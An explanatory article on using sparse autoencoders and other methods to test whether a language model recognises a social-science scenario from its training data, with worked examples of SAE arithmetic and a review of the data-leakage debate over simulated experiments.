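# Using sparse autoencoders to test whether a language model already knows a text or scenario

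## Data leakage in simulations and how a sparse autoencoder reads a model

Social scientists have begun to run experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human participants. In some, a model is given a short description of the rules, and perhaps of the person it is to play, and outputs how much money to offer a stranger. In others, a few dozen copies of a model exchange arguments about a news story until the opinions they express settle. *Bias Cascade* (2026) lists comparing institutions, designing interventions and rehearsing experiments among the uses of such *generative simulations*. But the model was trained on text from a large part of the internet, quite possibly including the papers that describe the original experiment and its outcome. If the simulated players behave as people did, the researcher cannot tell from the behaviour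 alone whether it came from the situation in the prompt or from a published result in the training text.

Computer scientists call this problem *data leakage*. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, use the term for testing a model on data it was trained on. Leakage is a well-known and often manageable problem when researchers use a model to analyse data. In a simulation, the findings themselves can leak, because a model that was not trained on a particular prompt may still have been trained on many papers about how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg point out that, similarly, economics students are more likely than other people to reach the equilibrium outcome in coordination games.

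*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) estimates how often models recognise the purpose of a simulation. For its latest version, from September 2026, the researchers collected 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. They gave the studies' instructions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model to infer what the simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot on 39 papers with older models such as GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the increase to more capable models, but the two samples of papers also differ, which may explain part of it.

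The models missed the study's purpose less than 5% of the time in bargaining games, but about 30% of the time in studies of opinion and information. In the best-known bargaining game, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) dispute Barrie and Törnberg's critique of their own naming game simulation, but concede the point about data leakage for the ultimatum game. They report that in informal trials in early 2024, most models, when asked, answered that they had based their choices on the existing literature.

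However, a model that recognises an experiment may not replay its result. *Bias Cascade* tested models on effects from classic social science studies and found that a model could judge an effect correctly and still fail to reproduce it when playing the participants. Asking a model whether it recognises the experiment also has a weakness. The answer to a question such as "does this remind you of a known game?" shows what the model can come up with once the subject is raised, but nobody raises it during the simulation. It would therefore be useful to look at the model's internal state while it plays, which can be done with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

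### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, each a word or piece of a word, and passes them through a series of processing stages called *layers*. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. This list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M.

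An SAE can read a layer at more than one place. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, a running total for each token that passes to the next layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at all three places: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. The residual stream is a natural place to start if the question is what the model has computed so far, since it holds what the earlier layers have passed on. Reading only the residual stream still gives 9,000 activations for a 300-token prompt in a 30-layer model, each with hundreds or thousands of entries.

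Checking the entries one at a time for one that rises whenever the prompt describes, say, an economic game mostly fails, because single entries (and single neurons, the units inside the MLP) tend to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for the residual-stream entry that best represented an apostrophe, the one they found represented different information depending on how high its value was.

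### Superposition

The leading hypothesis about why this happens is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. It can do so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own entry. A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if the model represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one concept picks up a bit of the others.

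*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three concepts in an activation of two numbers. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows start at the same point, 120 degrees apart. A concept's reading is the projection of the activation onto its arrow. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If two concepts are present, each at strength 1, each of them reads only ½. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

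Superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once. That seems a reasonable assumption for text, since any one sentence touches on very few of the things that sentences can be about. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two concepts lie at right angles, each with its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. With or without superposition, if a model does represent "this is an ultimatum game", it probably does so as a direction spread over many entries, and nobody knows in advance which direction.

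### What the sparse autoencoder computes

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a middle stage. As *Position* (2025) explains, a classic use is compression, where the middle stage is narrower than the input. In a sparse autoencoder the middle can be wider than the input, and the restriction is that only a few of its entries may differ from zero at any one time. In symbols:

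f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, with n entries. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights E, adds an offset b, and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. The result f has M entries, where M is much larger than n, and nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is a *feature*, and its value is how active the feature is on that token. Each feature also has a direction, which is one column of the table D. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activity, then adds up the results and an offset c to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The set of all the directions is the *dictionary*.

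Some researchers, including McDougall and colleagues, call the entries of f "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts the model actually uses, which an SAE may or may not have found.

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The difference x − x̂ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the first term is its squared length. S(f) is a penalty for using the dictionary, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Cunningham and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activities, as S(f). This stage uses no labels. The hope is that if the model builds its activations out of a few directions at a time, an SAE that has to describe them with a few directions at a time will learn roughly the same directions.

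This is a hope that has not been proven, at least for real models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE that uses only one feature per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, but we would learn nothing from it.

Here is the arithmetic for an activation with two entries, (2.0, 1.0), with both offsets at zero. Suppose the dictionary has one feature with direction (1, 0) and another with direction (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder finds them active at 1.2 and 1.0. The decoder computes

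1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.8)

and the reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.2). Its squared length is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The squared length of the activation is 4 + 1 = 5, so the SAE has missed 1.6% of it.

Training can favour this answer over the exact one, in which both features are active at 1.25, because the L1 penalty grows with the size of the activities as well as their number. The activities add up to 2.5 in the exact answer and 2.2 in this one, so for any λ above about 0.27, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the 0.08 of extra error. This bias towards activities that are too small is called shrinkage.

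A sparse autoencoder can also lower the L1 penalty without using fewer directions, by making a direction longer and its activity smaller. For example, doubling the second direction to (1.2, 1.6) and halving its activity to 0.5 lowers the penalty but leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Researchers commonly prevent this by holding every direction at length 1 during training.

### TopK and JumpReLU

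In the early SAEs σ was the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows a problem with this function. If the example had a third feature, with direction (0, 1), the encoder might give it a raw value of 0.1 even though its concept is absent, and ReLU would keep that value. Training could remove it by lowering the feature's offset, but then the feature's value would also be 0.1 too low wherever the concept is present. Google DeepMind (2024) describes this as a conflict between detecting which features are present and estimating their strength.

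A *TopK* SAE, the version that Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it removes the stray third feature and leaves the other two unchanged. Because k fixes the number of active features directly, the main loss needs no sparsity penalty and is just the squared reconstruction error.

*JumpReLU* gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 for all three features would have the same effect here. The number of active features can then differ from token to token. The penalty is the number of active features (L0), regardless of their strength, so it causes no shrinkage. But because this count changes in jumps, a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss. Ordinary training therefore provides no signal about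 which way to move it, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to estimate the signal from values close to the threshold.

There is still a trade-off between a short description and a complete one. Letting in the third feature at 0.1 would change the rebuilt activation to (1.8, 0.9) and cut the miss from 1.6% to 1%, but the description would then include a feature that doesn't belong there. The threshold matters when testing for prior knowledge because the test checks whether a feature is active on a prompt, and counting stray values as activity would make the result unreliable.

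Real dictionaries are far larger than this one. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4 and measured how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their tests were dead, meaning that they were not active once in 10 million tokens. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE.

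Most researchers will not train their own SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million features and was trained with a target of between 10 and 150 active features per token. For each token of a simulation prompt, a researcher therefore gets a list of perhaps a few dozen numbered features and how strongly each one is active.

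### Giving a feature its label

Features do not come with labels. To find out what feature 556 stands for, for example, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. There are thousands or millions of features, too many to label by hand. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach, which is to give the passages to another language model and ask it for a label.

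A label of this kind is a hypothesis about when the feature will be active, and it is possible to test it. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the labels. Then a language model that saw only the label had to predict how active the feature would be on other texts, and the correlation between prediction and reality was the label's score. Here are the first five features from one layer, in the arbitrary order of the dictionary:

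| GPT-4's label (shortened) | Score |
| --- | --- |
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The second label sounds as sensible as the others but is worse than having no label. These are early results from a small model, and the average SAE feature still scored better than single entries of the activation did. Still, a reader who sees only the labels cannot tell which scored 0.57 and which scored −0.11. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test of the same kind, in which the model has to sort passages by whether the feature is active.

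Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depended mostly on catching the cases where the feature was active and very little on avoiding false alarms. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. In a milder example from Cunningham and colleagues, feature 556 looked like an apostrophe feature but did not activate on many apostrophes, and two other features covered the ones in words like "we'll" and "don't".

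A feature's top passages can fit several labels. If they all describe the ultimatum game, the feature might stand for the game itself, for dividing a sum of money, for unfair treatment, or for the prose style of experimental economics. Choosing between these labels requires texts that fit some of them but not others, such as a story about two sisters splitting an inheritance. Even a label that passes such tests only describes when the feature is active. Shi and colleagues stress that the network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

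To find out how a model uses a feature, researchers change the model's activations and see how the output changes. *Steering* adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, and *ablation* removes it. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated feature 556, the prediction that fell the most was the "s" that often follows an apostrophe. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier fitted directly to activations that the researcher has labeled, for example as "known game" and "new game", so it doesn't need the dictionary.

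### From a feature to a test of prior knowledge

Finding a feature that correlates with prior knowledge requires a *contrast set* of matched prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the model knows the content. A feature's *separation score* is the share of known prompts on which it is active minus the share of unknown prompts on which it is active. If a feature is active on 45 of 50 prompts about established games and on 5 of 50 about newly invented ones, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature that is active on every prompt, or on none, scores 0.

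What counts as "known" depends on the question. *Verbatim memorisation* is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. *Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether a given document was in the training data. For simulations, the more relevant notion is *scenario recognition*, where the model internally represents the situation in the prompt as a known type of game, study or story. Scenario recognition doesn't depend on any particular document or memorised sentence, so it is harder to check against a record of the model's training data.

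Barrie and Törnberg brought SAEs into the debate about simulations in 2025, after setting aside some simpler remedies. They thought that disguising a game, for instance by replacing its options with unusual characters, would probably not stop a model from recognising the structure. A completely new game would avoid the leak, but researchers would have to invent one worth studying and show that models behave like people in it. Barrie and Törnberg named "interpretability probing with sparse autoencoders" among the "promising avenues" for combating data leakage, alongside measuring how predictable the text of a prompt is to the model. They called it "an open question" whether either technique would help with generative simulations. Their SAE proposal takes up half a sentence and cites only the study by Cunningham and colleagues, who found features, scored their labels and used the features to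 edit the model's behaviour, but did not use them to test whether a model had met a text or situation before.

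## Deciding what "the model knows this scenario" means

Before building a contrast set, a researcher has to decide what counts as knowing. Someone who says that a model "knows the ultimatum game" may mean any of these:

1. The model can recite the text of a published experiment (verbatim memorisation).
2. The model knows the findings. Asked what happened, it answers that most people offered close to half of the money and that many turned down small offers.
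3. The model recognises this prompt as an ultimatum game (scenario recognition), whether or not it ever outputs the name.
4. The recognition changes what the model does. It makes a different offer from the one it would have made without recognising the game.

People who run simulations worry mostly about the change in behaviour, which is also the hardest of these claims to show because it requires comparing the model with itself in the same situation without the recognition. The other claims don't establish it or one another. A model may know the findings but fail to connect them with a story about two sisters and an inheritance. It may recognise the game from its rules but be unable to recite a line of any paper. It may also recognise the game, know the findings and still play differently, much as happened in *Bias Cascade*.

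### What a player can work out from the payoffs

Sensible play can also look like remembered play. The dispute over the naming game, mentioned in the previous section, is an example. In the disputed version, two players each choose a word, and both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.

Suppose the options are F and J, both players chose F in the last round, and one of them now thinks that the other will choose F again with probability p. The expected payoffs are

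F: 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

J: 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

F is better whenever p is above ½. At p = 0.6, for example, F is worth 40 points and J only 10. So a player who thinks the partner is even slightly more likely than not to repeat a successful choice should repeat it too. A player can work this out with some arithmetic, or just common sense, without knowing any game theory. But "stick with what worked" is also the advice in textbooks on coordination games. If a model repeats F after a match, we can't tell from that choice whether it recalled the advice or worked it out.

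The ultimatum game is better in this respect because the payoffs alone don't predict what experiments find. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but real people often reject low offers. If a simulated responder rejects 10% of the pot, the payoffs alone can't explain it. But the model may have learned this behavior from novels and newspapers, which often describe people who resent an unfair share, rather than from the experimental literature.

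### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Flint Ashery and colleagues had populations of Llama and Claude models play this game. In every round, the simulation paired agents at random. Each agent saw the rules, its own score and its own past rounds, but not what the rest of the group was doing, and then picked an option. After enough rounds, the whole population used the same option, which the researchers describe as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. The prompt describes a game in which "Player 1" faces "Player 2" for 100 rounds and does not mention a population.

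One of Barrie and Törnberg's two objections is about the simulation's code, not training data. After a match, the code cuts an agent's list of words down to the one that matched, which in itself makes another match on that word more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement within pairs is not the same as agreement across a group.

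A small example shows that they are right. Suppose Ann and Ben settle on F, Cem and Dora settle on J, and all four then refuse to change. With random pairing, each of them meets a partner with the same word one time in three and averages (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0 points per round. If all four used the same word, they would average 100. Refusing to change after a success is the best policy in a fixed pair, but in a group it can prevent the consensus that the simulation produced.

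The other objection was leakage. To test for it, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it reminded them of any model or theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1, itself one of the 14, coded the answers, and the researchers checked its coding by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the expected move. They did less well at predicting convergence, although many did so correctly. In the answer that Barrie and Törnberg print in full, GPT-4.1 describes a repeated coordination game, links it to the formation of social conventions and predicts that the players will quickly lock in to one action, but it does not mention the naming game.

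This is decent evidence that models can place the game in a broad family when asked, but weaker evidence of recall. The best move after a success follows from the payoffs, and asking *how* the game will converge assumes that it does. Asking the models the same questions about a game with similar payoffs that nobody had written about would have helped.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also noticed that when the models wrote about "global" convergence, they described two players converging with each other. The researchers then replaced the last question with one about whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and put it to eight models five times each. All 40 answers described a two-player game. The researchers argue that the models were probably not drawing on papers about the naming game, since most of those papers involve large populations.

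I think this inference is weak, because the prompt describes a two-player game and a model that reads it correctly will give that answer whatever else it has recognised.

The most capable models added that in a population the best strategy would depend on how the group evolved. They had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it because the prompt gave them no reason to.

The evidence from the populations' behaviour is stronger. Flint Ashery and colleagues planted small groups of agents that always played the losing word, and these committed minorities overturned conventions the rest of the population had already adopted. Agents that simply recognised a coordination game and followed the advice to keep the winning word should not have switched. In populations of Llama-3.1-70B, the convention sometimes collapsed with no committed agents at all, and everyone moved to the other word. The researchers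 attribute this to what they call collective bias, in which a group can favour one word even if its members, tested alone, favour neither. The strength and direction of the bias differ between models. It is hard to see how published findings could produce this pattern, because no paper on conventions predicts whether F or J will win.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue, more generally, that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses what it knows about it. The instructions in the prompt may override prior knowledge, and Barrie and Törnberg's questions cannot rule this out. Flint Ashery and colleagues admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

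Barrie and Törnberg showed that models can recognise the type of game, and that convergence alone does not reveal where the agents' choices came from. They did not show that any agent used what it recognised. Flint Ashery and colleagues showed that the populations were not following a fixed script. But an individual rule such as "play what your recent partners have been playing" would also let a minority tip the group, and a model could have taken that rule from the literature on games, from the payoffs, or from ordinary text about fitting in. We cannot tell which source it used from the population's behaviour.

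The two sides come closest to agreement on the ultimatum game. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because its literature does not prescribe a winning word, whereas the ultimatum game has a well-known result that a model could copy. In their informal trials, most models attributed their own choices to the literature. This is the only evidence in the exchange that bears directly on whether models use what they know, but it relies on the models' accounts of themselves, and the researchers call the tests non-systematic.

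### Asking about hundreds of simulations

The audit of simulation studies in *The PIMMUR Principles* also relied on asking. Its overall recognition rate of 65.2% hides large differences between kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Purpose recognised |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic games | 84% |
| – bargaining over a division | 95% |
| – coordination games | 63% |
| Opinion and information | 70% |
| Interpersonal and group processes | 57% |
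| Collective behaviour | 56% |
| – crowd movement | 8% |
| Social cognition | 48% |

Strategic games fared worst, but coordination games, which include the naming game, did better than most of them. The figure for coordination games is shaky because the audit found only eight such studies, and the percentages for single models move in steps of 20 points, which suggests that only five studies had instructions complete enough to judge.

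To count as recognising a study, a model had to name the social phenomenon and describe its mechanism correctly, as judged by three language models. This is a stricter test than vague familiarity, but a model can still pass it by inferring the study's purpose from the prompt, without remembering the study. In one simulation of fake news, the instructions explained that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and told the agents to do the same, so anyone could guess what the study was about. The six models judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered the agents excessively, so some of the 65.2% probably reflects inference from the prompt rather than knowledge of the literature.

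The researchers also tested whether recognition changes behaviour. They reran a simulation of social balance, the theory that groups of three tend towards stable patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original version, agents saw a list of who liked whom, which made the theory easy to spot, and they often cited it by name in their reasoning. In the new version, they had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

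The drop is large, and the explicit references to the theory make it plausible that recognition contributed. But the redesign also gave the agents less information about each other. An agent that isn't sure who its friend's enemies are will be less able to side against them, even if its training data never mentioned balance theory. A clean test would hide the theory and leave the agents' information about each other unchanged.

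### Guessing the source, citing it, and finding it predictable

Some researchers have asked models to identify a scenario's source, which is more specific than the purpose of a study. Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) built 245 scenario templates from film and television scripts for *AgentSense*. They worried that a model might remember the plot, so they had GPT-4o replace identifying details, such as a mention of Facebook's headquarters, and swapped the characters for invented ones. They then asked 11 models to guess the original script from the background description. The models succeeded between 3% and 7% of the time.

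Mou and colleagues take this as proof that the disguise works. The models could rarely name the script, but a model that can't name a script could still be influenced by how such scenes usually go. In a second test in the same study, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the characters' private information before any conversation had taken place. GPT-4o got 62% right, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. It may have remembered something, or the background may have made some answers more plausible than others. The researchers treat the score as a baseline for reasoning, which seems sensible given how badly the models did at naming scripts, but either explanation could account for the score.

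In other cases, the model mentions the source without being asked about it. *It Knew Too Much* examines models' answers to a World Values Survey question about how far people trust others in general. The answers correlated strongly with the known results for different language communities, and the models referred to those results and to the wider literature without direct prompting. This is better evidence of recognition than an answer to a leading question, because nobody suggested the connection. Subtle changes to the task could strengthen the correlation or practically eliminate it, so a match with human data under one wording does not reliably predict how the model will answer under another.

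Barrie and Törnberg proposed *perplexity* as a check that does not require the model to answer anything. It measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If a model assigns four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, roughly what it would be if each token were one of three equally likely options. A text that appeared many times in the training data should have low perplexity.

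Barrie and Törnberg did not test perplexity on a simulation prompt. Perplexity is most relevant to recitation, and even there a low value may only mean that the prompt is written in plain, repetitive English. An ultimatum game rewritten with odd names and an unusual currency would have a higher perplexity, but the model might recognise it just as easily. Researchers who attempt membership inference face similar problems.

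### Forecasting the past

Economists who want to know whether language models can forecast have worked out the underlying problem more formally. An easy test is to have a model "forecast" something that has already happened and compare its answer with the record. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that this test cannot work for dates before the model's training cutoff.

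Let θ be the model's actual weights, and let θₜ be the weights it would have had if its training data had ended at date t. The researcher wants to know how the model with weights θₜ would answer a question asked at date t. That model doesn't exist, so the researcher asks the one with weights θ. A correct answer may be a good forecast or a memory of the outcome, and a wrong answer may be a bad forecast or an imitation of what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the answers from θ are compatible with every possible forecast from θₜ.

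Their measurements suggest that the worry is realistic. For months before its cutoff of October 2023, GPT-4o gave the US unemployment rate with an average error of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for later months. They also told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between 2010 and the real cutoff, so the instruction made no visible difference. It was right for only 40% of quarters after the real cutoff, but there were too few of them for that figure to be precise.

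Disguising the text did not help much either. GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymised earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, even after researchers had removed names, numbers, places and dates. The result for the film scripts was very different, which suggests that a disguise that works for one kind of material may fail for another. *MemTrial* (2026) found a similar problem in investing. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1-mini's portfolios beat an equal split between assets by 0.13 percentage points per month in the period before the model's cutoff, but trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

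The same reasoning applies to simulations, where the model is asked to behave like a participant rather than to forecast. A model may offer 45% because it responds to the situation much as people do, or because it has absorbed the published average. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may judge a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative, even if it never saw that article. The debate about games tends to miss the equivalent problem, that a model may make fair offers because it has absorbed many accounts of fair offers, without identifying the prompt as any particular game. In that case the findings have leaked, and a test for recognition would not detect the leak.

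Forecasters can address this by asking about events after the cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects estimates of economic indicators before their official release. A simulation could use an unpublished experiment, but the training data may still cover the effect, because new experiments often test old effects. Using new scenarios is also rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which used new scenarios. Another option is to build a model closer to θₜ. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests training models only on historical text, which would exclude experiments from later decades.

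*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to test directly whether a model uses what it remembers. It asks the model in a separate query which way an outcome went, and takes the probability of the answer's first token as a measure of recall. It then tests with a regression whether the model's forecasts are more informative where recall is stronger. If they are, the model is probably using memory to make them. A version for simulations might test whether models that recognise a game more reliably also come closer to the human results. However, more capable models may do both for unrelated reasons, so it would be safer to compare different prompts within one model.

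### Recognition that never reaches the output

All these checks depend on what a model outputs, and a model can wrongly claim or deny knowing something. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models whether they remembered past events and required at least two verifying details. One model knew that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but gave the date as September 22 instead of September 15. In other cases, models reported remembering outcomes that never happened.

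On questions about the future, the models' forecasts were further from prediction-market prices where they had these false memories of similar past events. This link was about three times as strong as the one for events they did not remember at all. The study is observational, so it does not prove that the false memories caused the poor forecasts, but it is a reason to check which scenario a model thinks it is seeing, as well as whether it recognises one. In the dictator game, for example, the second player has to accept whatever the first one offers. A model that mistakes it for an ultimatum game might make generous offers because it thinks the second player can reject low ones.

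A model can also recognise a game without mentioning it. Most simulation prompts ask for a choice and perhaps a short reason, and a reason such as "I want to be fair" doesn't show whether the model has represented the game as a famous experiment. Asking for fuller reasoning only partly solves this. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which models' written explanations left out parts of the prompt that had systematically affected their answers. A reference to the literature in the transcript is therefore worth taking seriously as evidence of recognition, but we can infer little from its absence.

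The opposite error is just as easy to make, because asking the question raises the subject. GPT-4.1 may have connected the naming game with coordination games only when Barrie and Törnberg asked it to. They also asked before any play, and recognition might change during a game. In a naming game with human participants, several people guessed partway through that they were no longer playing with the same partner. A model might similarly need a few rounds of history before it represents the game as familiar. To find out by asking, a researcher would have to interrupt the simulation and add a question the agents would not otherwise see. The model computes its activations in every round anyway, so a researcher can save them and run a sparse autoencoder on them afterwards without changing the game.

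## Choosing the model and prompts and finding recognition features

A researcher has to run a model to save its activations. This rules out simulations on closed models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, because their makers sell access to the models' text output but not their activations. The makers could run the test themselves; Gao and colleagues were at OpenAI when they trained their SAE on GPT-4. Someone else could feed a transcript of the simulation to an open model and read its activations, but this would show only what the open model recognises.

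A model with public weights also needs its own SAEs, because each SAE fits one layer of one model. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran some of their naming games on Llama-3.1-70B, which has public weights, but the best-known Llama SAEs are for other models. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire covers Llama 3.3 70B. Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope for two Gemma 2 models in July 2024 and its successor for Gemma 3 in December 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models.

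| SAEs | Language models | Base or chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | base |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | chat |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | both |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B | base, except for the 27B |

A base model has only learned to continue text. Simulations mostly use chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The model also needs to be reasonably capable to simulate a player, so the 27B models and Llama 3.3 70B are the obvious candidates. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) has already used an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B while it played the ultimatum game, but to look for features related to altruism rather than recognition.

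An even newer set, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, is a poor choice for this purpose. Its developer trained it only on coding text, so it probably has few features for bargaining. More general sets may not be released for every new model, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

The computing demands are moderate. At two bytes per parameter, a 27B model takes up about 54 GB of memory. The activations are much smaller. Qwen3.5-27B's have 5,120 entries per token, so a 500-token prompt takes about 5 MB per layer. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets anyone browse features online, but it doesn't run new prompts, so researchers have to run those themselves.

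### Layer, token and dictionary

The next decision is which of the many activations to read. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had to make this choice in *Do I Know This Entity?*, when they looked for features that show whether a model knows a particular basketball player, film, city or song. Their study is the best template for a test on scenarios because it covers the whole procedure, from labelling the prompts to steering the model.

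They read the residual stream at the last token of each name. A model computes a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "Michael" does not depend on whether "Jordan" follows. Their analysis of the model's attention supports this choice. Attention in early layers merges the parts of a name into its last token, and attention in later layers retrieves facts such as the player's team from that token.

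Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best features separated known from unknown names increasingly well up to about layer 9, after which the separation levelled off. Features that worked for all four kinds of name were also concentrated in the middle layers, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start, though not layer 9 in particular. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) places the two features that Ferrando and colleagues finally chose at layers 13 and 15.

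The size of the SAE's dictionary affects what the search can find. McDougall and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for economic games that is active on 80 of 100 known prompts and no unknown ones, for a separation score of 0.8. In a larger dictionary, it might split into a bargaining feature and a coordination feature, each active on 40 known prompts. Each would score only 0.4, even though the model is the same. But the larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for the ultimatum game itself.

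It therefore makes sense to try SAEs of more than one size, but the choice is limited by which ones are publicly available. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer, but has SAEs with a million features at only four depths (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model).

An SAE trained on the chat model's own activations is the better match for a simulation. McDougall and colleagues made theirs by further training the base model's SAEs on conversations, with prompts from public collections and answers from Gemma. If only a base-model SAE exists, it may still work. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with SAEs for the base model and used them to change the chat model's behaviour.

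### Labelling the names and scoring the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 names from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts such as a film's director or a city's country. They prompted the model to supply several facts about each name. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer, which could easily be luck, since a model that has never come across a song may still guess that its genre is pop.

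Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are imperfect. A model might guess two facts correctly, or know a good deal about a player but none of the facts on the list. These errors matter less for finding features than for grading the model, because a few wrong labels make the difference between the groups less clear but don't create one.

They used 50% of the names to find features, 10% to choose settings such as steering strength, and 40% for the final tests. The split is necessary because each layer has thousands of features, and some will separate any two groups of names by chance.

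Then they computed each feature's separation score, which is the fraction of known names that activate it minus the fraction of unknown names that do. For example, a feature that is active on 164 of 200 known names and 18 of 200 unknown names scores 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction, so this feature would score −0.73. A feature counts as active at any value above zero, so the score doesn't reflect how strongly it responds.

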